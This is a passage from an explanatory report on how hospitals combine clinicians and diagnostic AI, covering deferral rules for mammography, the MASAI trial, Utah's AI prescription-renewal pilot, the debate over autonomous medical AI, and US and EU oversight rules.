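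A hospital could respond by showing the advice automatically late in a shift, but this could bring back alert fatigue. It could instead show the advice automatically only when the AI disagrees with the physician's orders, much as Penda's red warnings do. The pilot tested neither option, so it can't show whether tired physicians would read advice they no longer ask for.

### Effects on RAIR and RSR

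Few of these studies provide enough information to calculate RAIR and RSR. For the rest, the table gives the nearest available result.

| Measure | Effect on RAIR (accepting useful corrections) | Effect on RSR (resisting wrong advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the AI's opinion first | Not measured; scores for diagnosis and next steps were higher than with the AI second | Not measured |
| Requiring the clinician to answer first | Probably lower; radiologists agreed less with right advice | Probably higher; radiologists agreed less with wrong advice |
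| Describing a finding instead of giving an instruction | Not measured | Not measured; biased advice did less harm |
| Delaying advice or showing it on request | Not measured in clinicians | Not measured in clinicians; over-reliance fell among lay people |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Unknown; the average score rose for right and wrong advice combined | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Not measured; clinicians lose any right answers that the software hides | Not measured; most of the damage from wrong predictions disappeared |
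| Offering several alternatives in an alert | Not measured; more physicians chose an alternative | Not measured |
| Grading warnings by severity | Not measured; officers fully followed 19.5% of red warnings | Not measured |
| Leaving advice for clinicians to open | Not measured; use fell from 68% to 30% | Not measured |

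## Dividing cases between clinicians and AI

A clinician still has to decide about every patient, however the hospital displays an AI's advice. The alternative is to divide the cases, so that the AI decides those it is most likely to get right, the clinician decides those where a person is likely to do better, and only the remaining cases go to both. Researchers call this deferral, because the AI defers to the clinician on some cases.

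With deferral, wrong AI advice can't sway clinicians in the cases they decide alone, but the AI's mistakes can go unnoticed in the cases that no clinician reviews. If the AI wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she gets a reassuring letter, and the clinic learns of the mistake only if her cancer is found some other way.

### How a deferral rule works

For each case, the rule estimates the expected harm from the AI's mistakes and from the clinician's. It adds the cost of the clinician's time to the clinician's total, then assigns the case to whichever has the lower total.

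On a screening mammogram, the decision is whether to recall the woman for further tests. Let *p* be the chance that she has cancer, given the AI's score. Let *M* be the harm of a missed cancer, *F* the harm of a needless recall and *T* the cost of a radiologist's reading. If the radiologist misses a share *u* of cancers and recalls a share *v* of healthy women, the expected costs are:

AI clears her: p × M

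AI recalls her: (1 − p) × F

Radiologist decides: p × u × M + (1 − p) × v × F + T

Suppose a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, and a reading is a tenth as bad as a needless recall. Then *M* is 100, *F* is 1 and *T* is 0.1. The radiologist misses 20 per cent of cancers and recalls 5 per cent of healthy women. The AI sorts 10,000 hypothetical women into three groups by score.

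| AI's score | Women | Chance of cancer | Cost if AI clears | Cost if AI recalls | Cost if radiologist decides | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | AI clears |
| Middle | 2,700 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.35 | Radiologist |
| High | 300 | 10% | 10.00 | 0.90 | 2.15 | AI recalls |

With these costs, the radiologist should decide when the chance of cancer is between the two confidence thresholds, about 0.19 and 4.1 per cent. The next table compares the results for all 10,000 women.

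| | Missed cancers | Needless recalls | Radiologist readings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists decide everything | 12.8 | 497 | 10,000 | 2,777 |
| AI decides everything | 7.0 | 2,943 | 0 | 3,643 |
| Cases divided | 12.4 | 404 | 2,700 | 1,914 |

Dividing the cases costs least, mainly because it saves 7,300 readings. It misses about as many cancers as the radiologists would, but in different women. Radiologists would have found 5 or 6 of the 7 cancers in the low-scoring group, whose scans no radiologist reads under this approach. But the AI recalls 6 women in the high-scoring group whose cancers the radiologists would have missed.

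The thresholds depend on a value judgement as well as on accuracy. If a missed cancer were 200 times as bad as a needless recall, radiologists should read the low-scoring mammograms too. A clinic could also consider having radiologists read some mammograms with the AI's advice, and assess that option using the error rates of radiologists who have seen the advice.

### When the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on low scores carrying the same cancer risk as when the clinic set the thresholds. Suppose the clinic buys a new scanner whose images the AI reads poorly, and the share of low-scoring women who have cancer rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. The AI now wrongly clears 28 women instead of 7. Radiologists would have missed only 5 or 6 of those 28 cancers, so they should take over the group, but the rule still uses the old estimate and leaves every case to the AI. Poor calibration causes the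 same errors from the first day if the AI reports a 0.1 per cent chance of cancer when the true chance is 0.4 per cent.

Radiologists could check the AI by reading a random sample of the mammograms it cleared, but a single audit of 5 per cent, or 350 women, can't reliably tell a safe rule from one that misses four times as many cancers. Before the shift, radiologists would find at least one cancer in about a quarter of such audits. After the shift, they would find about one cancer per audit on average, but about a third of audits would still find none.

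Deferral can also change how clinicians handle the cases they receive. In the experiment that hid an AI's doubtful predictions, clinicians who knew the AI had withheld its answer missed more diagnoses than those working without AI. A rule based on how clinicians perform when they read every case may overestimate their performance on the cases the AI passes to them.

### CoDoC

Google researchers published an early medical example in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier version of the article, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes CoDoC, a program that learns when an existing diagnostic AI should defer to clinicians. CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases, but not access to the AI's inner workings.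 It uses these data to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each level of confidence. Because a small set may contain only a few dozen cancers, it smooths the estimates so that one unusual case can't move a threshold for deferring far.

The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. When CoDoC deferred doubtful cases to this process, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists alone and recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48. Radiologist readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so no radiologist would have looked at roughly two thirds of the mammograms.

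A second version deferred to one radiologist and needed only 0.15 readings per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate than double reading, although it caught 64.4 per cent of the 414 cancers and double reading caught 67.6 per cent. It missed about 13 more cancers than double reading but raised slightly fewer false alarms.

CoDoC didn't help every AI. The researchers also tested it with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms for three of them but not for the two most accurate. There was still almost no improvement when the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by letting it use up to ten separate score ranges and tuning it on the test cases themselves. Deferring to clinicians helps only if they do better than the AI on some cases and the AI's score helps to identify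 those cases.

The researchers also tested a mammography AI on patients from a US screening centre it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. After they retuned CoDoC on other patients from that centre, dividing cases between the radiologists and the AI once again did better than either alone. Local data can therefore fix the rule for dividing cases when the patient population changes, but only if someone notices the change and collects the data.

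All of these results come from replaying decisions that radiologists had already made. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical. A large randomised trial has since tested using AI scores to divide radiologists' work, though with a different system and a more cautious split.

### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group of the MASAI trial, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

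*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the latest results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups in equal numbers. The table adds accuracy figures from epocrates and earlier MASAI results on workload and cancers detected from ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

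| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers detected at screening | 29% more | – |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% less | – |

If standard screening takes two readings per woman, the saving implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms were each read by only one radiologist. The trial is strong evidence that having one radiologist read these mammograms did not make screening worse.

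The trial is weaker evidence that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12 per cent reduction claimed in a press release on ecancer corresponds to only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With counts that small, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The formal finding was non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The AI group also had fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers, but those counts are even smaller.

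Standard screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a 29 per cent increase in detection is about 1.4 extra per 1,000. Because interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

The trial can't isolate the effect of dividing the readings, because the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The marks may account for all of the extra detections. Radiologists could even have missed a few cancers because most mammograms were read only once, while the marks helped them find more than enough others to compensate. Separating the two effects would require four groups: double reading with and without marks, and score-based reading with and without marks.

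### Systems that may decide alone

A few systems have permission to go further and act autonomously, each within a narrow task.

| System | What it may decide alone | What it leaves to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, for diabetic eye disease (US) | Whether an adult with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist or can return for screening in a year | Diagnosis and treatment of those it refers |
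| ChestLink, for chest X-rays (Europe) | That an X-ray is normal | Every X-ray it doesn't report as normal |
| Doctronic, for prescriptions (Utah pilot) | Renewal of listed drugs, after an initial period in which physicians approve every one | New drugs, changed doses, controlled substances and uncertain cases |
| Legion, for psychiatric prescriptions (Utah pilot) | Renewal of some psychiatric drugs, after an initial period of physician checks | New drugs, changed doses, controlled substances, antipsychotics and patients with warning signs |

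In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI software system, to detect diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild. The disease damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment with a specialist, who can correct the error. A missed case is more serious because the patient may wait a year for the next check. The authorisation covers only this disease, so a negative result doesn't mean the eyes are healthy.

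ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays, may report one without a radiologist only when it finds nothing wrong. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that otherwise argues against autonomous medical AI, reports that ChestLink has 99.9 per cent sensitivity and can report 36.4 per cent of normal X-rays by itself. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays and half are normal. At those rates, ChestLink would report 182 of the normal ones alone, and a radiologist would read the other 818 X-rays. It would wrongly clear about one abnormal X-ray for every 2,000 X-rays taken. Most normal X-rays still go to radiologists because the software's threshold for clearing one is so strict. A hospital with sicker patients would save less time, because fewer of its X-rays would be normal.

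### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI authorise treatment rather than interpret an image. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The original list has 192 drugs. Many are low-risk, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but it also includes the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Renewing these can be dangerous if the patient's condition has changed. For example, the right dose of apixaban depends partly on how well the kidneys work.

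A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If the answers meet its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the request to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

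The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check each renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a stricter test, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total.

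Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). Patients keep their right to sue. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*).

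#### Results so far

The published results come from the first phase, when physicians still approved every renewal, so they don't yet show how the AI performs alone. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 per cent, and physicians considered 69 per cent of those escalations appropriate. Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore agreed with about 66 renewal recommendations and disagreed with 6 or 7, and they considered about 19 escalations appropriate and 9 inappropriate.

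The 6 or 7 disputed renewals matter most, because in the later phases they would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. They aren't necessarily the AI's mistakes, though. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risk.

The sample was small, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were also judging decisions the AI had already made, which may have influenced them. A fairer test would give independent physicians the same patient information without the AI's decision. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

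About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is only partly reassuring, because physicians were there to stop bad renewals and, even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent.

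The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered the board's concern about unsupervised renewals by pointing out that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase. That doesn't address the later phases, when human review becomes episodic, as Public Citizen (2026) objects. The smaller monthly samples would have the same weakness as the mammogram audit, because they could easily miss rare but serious mistakes.

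The state has since removed one drug from the list and tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care. Access to records could matter for a drug like apixaban, because a patient may not know that their kidney function has declined. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed whether the pilot should require such access, considering how often clinicians elsewhere renew prescriptions without a full record.

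Utah has also approved other pilots. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the state also had pilots with Nolla and August AI by October 2026. Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 months.

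## Whether a clinician should stay in the decision

The AI systems that are already allowed to decide alone each handle one narrow task, such as detecting diabetic eye disease or renewing a prescription. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla expect AI to go much further. In their August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI alone may soon do some medical tasks better than physicians, even physicians who use AI.

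According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, heard Vinod Khosla predict in the 2010s that AI would do 85 per cent of doctors' work by 2035, and thought it was nonsense. He reconsidered after Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California San Francisco, sent him his book *A Giant Leap*. Wachter is now one of the essay's more sympathetic critics.

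### The argument for autonomous AI

As reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

- Premise 1: Language models already rival or outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases.
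- Premise 2: When AI alone is better at a task than people alone, adding a person makes the result worse than the AI's own.
- Premise 3: Human supervision will get worse, because physicians distrust and overrule algorithms and are losing skill by relying on them.
- Conclusion: AI alone will probably be ready to provide better care in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

The forecast covers only cognitive tasks. The essay accepts that current robots can't perform surgery or deliver a baby by themselves. It also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that a few studies since 2024 found that physicians did as well as AI or better. One of these studies was on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Language models also remain unpredictable when testers try to make them fail.

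Two of the four writers stand to gain if the forecast is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides online primary care with AI, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In a later essay with a co-author, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod discloses his investment in his son's company and calls for experiments that put AI in control. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who finds the *JAMA* essay's central claim plausible, replies that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal to every such article from someone with no conflict of interest. Readers can check the essay's logic whoever wrote it, but its first premise depends on the choice of studies, so the financial interests are a good reason to examine that premise closely.

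### Does AI outperform physicians?

The table shows two of the results the essay cites, both reported by Medical Economics, and results from two other studies from 2026. The figures for OpenAI's o1 model, which a Harvard team tested in a study published in *Science*, come from Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. The figures for MIRA, an autonomous system described in *Nature*, come from Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta.

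| AI system | What the study measured | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint, 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Correct leading diagnosis, complex written cases | 60% | 15.9% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Correct diagnosis on arrival, 76 emergency patients | 67% | 50–55% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Correct diagnosis for the same patients, with more information | 82% | 70–79% |
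| MIRA | Correct diagnosis, 311 cases in simulated health records | 87.8% | 78.1% |

The results are consistent, and it would be hard to attribute them all to flaws in the studies. But several of the comparisons were unfair to the physicians. AMIE and the physicians consulted with actors by text message, which isn't how most doctors take a history. In another study the essay cites, Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, and ordered cheaper tests, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

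The *Science* study is closer to real practice because it used the records of actual patients at a Boston hospital. But according to *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* from You Can Know Things, the emergency comparison used only two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor. The comparison also tested listing likely diagnoses on arrival, whereas an emergency doctor's main job is to decide what to do next.

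The AI's advantage was also largest when the least information was available. It beat the higher of the two physicians' scores by 12 percentage points when patients arrived, but by only 3 points, or about two patients, once more was known. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this matters because emergency doctors don't act on the first list of diagnoses alone. They order tests, examine the patient and see how treatment works, and each step provides information that narrows the gap.

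The same study reported a much larger gap on treatment plans, with 89 per cent for the AI and 34 per cent for physicians. But allenlimd notes that the physicians' scores in five of the study's six experiments came from earlier publications. The AI and the physicians therefore didn't work under the same conditions at the same time, which makes the 55-point gap less reliable.

One trial the essay cites involved real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. A similar product, UpDoc, received FDA clearance in 2025. According to Gupta, clinicians set its targets and limits, and it may withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. Adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is much easier to hand over to AI than working out why someone is short of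 breath.

#### When patients use the AI themselves

Autonomous AI would also have to get the facts from patients. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read a medical scenario, then said what condition might be responsible and what they would do. Some consulted one of three language models, and the rest used any other source they liked.

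The models identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the scenarios directly. Participants who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than participants without them. Those using the models often left out details needed to identify the condition, or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the reply.

According to TecnoAndroid, Emanuel answers such criticism by saying that ChatGPT appeared less than four years ago and that his forecast concerns the next four. This is a fair point about the models, which dated from 2024. But they failed in conversation rather than in medical knowledge, so more medical knowledge wouldn't be enough. A system that asks good questions, as AMIE does, might fix the problem. However, AMIE's patients were actors who knew their symptoms, and real patients often don't know which of their symptoms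 are important. Testing a system like AMIE with participants like those in the Oxford study would be a better test than either study alone.

The first premise is therefore well supported for diagnosis from a complete written case, but much less so for the whole job of finding out what is wrong with a patient and treating it. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that the cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics. He attributes the lack of such tests to unsettled questions about regulation, liability and payment, and adds that nobody knows exactly how often physicians misdiagnose their patients. Without that figure, it's hard to say how accurate an AI would have to be to replace them.

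### Does adding a physician make the AI worse?

The second premise relies on analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Those results are averages, and Gupta notes that a minority of the teams in Liu and colleagues' 52 studies did better than either the human or the AI alone. A physician who reviews an AI's answers makes the results worse only if they reject more right answers than wrong ones.

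That becomes more likely as AI improves. Emanuel told Southwick that physicians who correct an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can also introduce errors. Suppose physicians review 10,000 AI decisions and correct half of its mistakes. The last column of the table shows how many right decisions they could change to wrong ones before their review did more harm than good.

| AI accuracy | AI mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Wrong overrides that cancel the benefit |
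|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500, or 1 in 18 right decisions |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50, or 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5, or 1 in 1,998 |

Hardly anyone could meet the standard in the last row. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rejected half of the AI's wrong recommendations, as assumed here, but also 16 per cent of the right ones. If rejecting wrong advice always led to the right decision and rejecting right advice always led to a wrong one, reviewers like these would do more harm than good with any AI that was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. Most participants were nurses judging short written cases, so physicians with real patients might do better, but they would have to do far better to improve on an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time.

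The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If physicians corrected 50 mistakes by an AI with 99 per cent accuracy but made 150 wrong overrides, their review would still be worthwhile if the mistakes they corrected were, on average, more than three times as harmful as the ones they made. That could easily be true if they mostly caught missed heart attacks and their wrong overrides mostly led to unnecessary blood tests. A hospital could also send disagreements to a second physician instead of letting the first one decide, which would take more time but prevent some of the wrong overrides.

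#### Will supervision get worse?

For its third premise, the essay states that about 75 per cent of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that physicians lose skill, although that study can't establish that AI caused the decline.

The two parts support the essay's conclusion only together. Physicians who had lost their skill and accepted every recommendation would be an unnecessary expense, but they would perform exactly as well as the AI alone. Physicians who distrusted the AI but kept their skill might overrule it too often, though they would also catch some of its mistakes. The danger is physicians who can no longer tell when the AI is wrong and still overrule it. That could happen, but people who rely on a machine enough to lose their skill seem unlikely to overrule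 it often.

The essay also compares medicine with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers, so a useful human contribution can disappear within about twenty years. But in chess the whole board is visible and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a medical AI may not have all the facts and patients may want different things.

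### Objections that a better AI could meet

A physician can notice things that nobody has entered in the record. The o1 model in the *Science* study read only text, so it couldn't see whether a patient looked grey or was struggling to breathe. Adam Hart, the emergency nurse who refused to start fluids, saw a dialysis catheter that the sepsis alert hadn't accounted for. This is a strong reason to keep clinicians involved today. It will weaken if AI systems can examine patients through cameras and sensors, and if nurses learn to record the information the AI needs.

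Even good information and the right diagnosis may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws this lesson from decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often measured whether staff had followed a recommended step, because that is easier than measuring whether patients recovered. Some of the steps turned out to have little effect on recovery. Ranji thinks research on AI is repeating this mistake by scoring diagnoses and test choices.

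Ranji's example is the trial at the Penda clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers using AI wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients didn't clearly have fewer treatment failures. The trial shows that a better diagnosis on paper isn't enough to establish a benefit, so his demand for trials that measure outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harm is reasonable. But the example is weaker than he suggests, because the result was compatible with as many as 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial also tested officers with AI rather than AI alone, so it doesn't show that autonomous AI would fail to help patients.

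These objections could disappear within a few years. If a large trial found that patients did better with AI alone and suffered serious harm no more often, missing facts and the weakness of test scores as evidence would no longer be good reasons to insist on a physician.

### Objections that would survive a better AI

The main US medical associations object to autonomous AI on principle. According to Medical Economics, the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, holds that AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making" of clinicians. The AMA titled a press release *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*.

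In the week of the *JAMA* essay, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that it lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as enduring duties of physicians. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told her that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine, which he called "an art". Neither the framework nor Whyte's comment is evidence that patients do better with a physician in the decision, and the AMA represents people whose work is at stake. But there are independent arguments for each duty.

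#### What the patient wants

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that chemotherapy would give an 80-year-old woman four more months on average, most of them with severe nausea. Whether she should have it depends on what she wants from those months. As Gupta argues, a diagnosis can't determine whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. The AMA's framework makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

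No improvement in accuracy would remove the need to ask the woman what matters to her. But this is a reason to let her decide, and she could do so without a physician if an AI asked her this and explained the choice well. Physicians don't always do this well. The bioethicist Lantos describes consulting many cardiologists, as well as ChatGPT, about a dangerous heart rhythm. The cardiologists offered him a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or drugs without making it clear which was right for him, and one told him he was in an "evidence-free zone".

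The duty to respect patients' values would therefore remain even with a better AI, but whether a physician is needed to fulfil it depends on whether physicians do so better than AI. Researchers could test this by having patients discuss such a choice with either a physician or an AI, then measuring how well the patients understood the choice and whether they later regretted their decision.

#### Who answers for a mistake

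*Beyond the Exam*, in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that whether an AI is qualified to decide alone depends on whether it can be held accountable like a physician, not on whether it passes tests. Some decisions should therefore stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. A physician who harms a patient may have to explain herself, pay damages or give up her licence, but software can't feel the threat of these consequences.

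Others could take on some of this accountability. A court could order the company to pay damages, and a regulator could withdraw the software from every hospital at once, which would protect more patients than suspending one physician. It is harder to replace a clinician who knew the patient, could have overruled the software and can explain why she didn't. The software's error rate may not satisfy a family that wants to know why their father went home untreated.

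However, keeping a physician in the decision provides real accountability only if she could have prevented the mistake. The legal scholar Michelle Mello has asked whether it is fair to make a physician answer for an AI she has learned to trust. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter describes an AI that was right the last 20 times before something went wrong, leaving the physician "holding the bag". If she had no practical way to spot the error, blaming her wouldn't make the next patient safer, and it might stop the patient's family from asking why the company sold the software or why the hospital bought it.

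One alternative is to license the AI itself. *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*, a critical blog post, describes a *JAMA* proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license systems that diagnose, recommend treatment or decide who needs urgent care without a clinician reviewing each case. According to Owens, the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 that considered assessing medical devices built on generative AI much as physicians are assessed. *Beyond the Exam* argues that examinations alone are not enough to justify autonomy. A licence could provide some of the accountability that examinations lack if it also required the company to report harm and pay for it.

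#### Whether patients want a human

Whyte asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency department and "be treated by an LLM". Many people would not. Emanuel himself expects the public to be less forgiving of deaths caused by machines than of deaths caused by people. Patients may reasonably care about how they are treated as well as whether they recover, so they might still prefer a physician even if AI were proven more accurate. That preference would justify giving patients a choice, but not requiring a physician for those who would prefer AI. Some patients might well choose an AI consultation now over a physician's appointment in six weeks.

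Wachter compares physicians to doormen, whom automatic doors could not fully replace because doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. He agrees with the *JAMA* essay that the human in a human-AI team sometimes makes the result worse, but TecnoAndroid reports that he considers people irreplaceable for giving a grave prognosis or guiding someone towards the right choice. Prasad doubts that this work requires a physician. He estimates that an oncologist might spend 5 per cent of the week on long end-of-life conversations, and suggests that a nurse chosen for a good bedside manner could have many of them.

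Wachter himself says that the buildings that kept their doormen are the luxury ones. His book describes a future in which algorithms and clinicians share the work of high-level medicine while most patients get only algorithms. Gupta warns India against this kind of AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. The objection is strong if a health system withdraws physicians from poor patients to save money, but weaker where patients already have no physician, because requiring one would leave them with no care at all.

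#### When the computers fail

Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. That need doesn't depend on how accurate AI is, and if AI does cause deskilling, it is also a reason to make clinicians practise without AI. But clinicians can stay ready as a backup without reviewing every AI decision.

### What US and European rules require

Neither the FDA's guidance on decision support nor the EU's AI Act requires a clinician to approve every AI decision. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised in January 2026, mainly explains which software is not regulated as a medical device because clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Developers can still sell other software if they meet the requirements for a device, as the makers of IDx-DR did.

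The guidance cites automation bias as a reason for caution, particularly in emergencies, when a clinician has too little time to review the reasons for a recommendation. The 2022 version was also strict about software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, because people are more likely to accept one answer than to choose among several. The FDA has since relaxed this and says it won't enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Developers no longer have to add pointless alternatives, but when the software is wrong, a clinician may see nothing that suggests a different answer.

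The exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge whether it is right. Being able to review the evidence evidently isn't enough. The physicians who used CORA could read the passages behind every answer, but when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own right answer for it.

The law professor Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that the vast majority of medical AI gets no federal review. Individual hospitals are left to do most of the checking, and some can't afford it. He adds that the same product can perform very differently from one hospital to another, so one hospital's checks may not protect patients elsewhere.

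Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement could help a nurse who recognises a false sepsis alert but needs a doctor's permission to ignore it.

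These duties don't yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

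Knowing about automation bias also does little to protect clinicians from it. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, altered recommendations misled physicians even though all of them had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

### Can a required check work?

A rule that a human must check every decision is hard to follow. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors warn of "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" from AI that is meant to assist them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The physician has to know when to trust a system that is usually right, often without seeing how it reached its answer.

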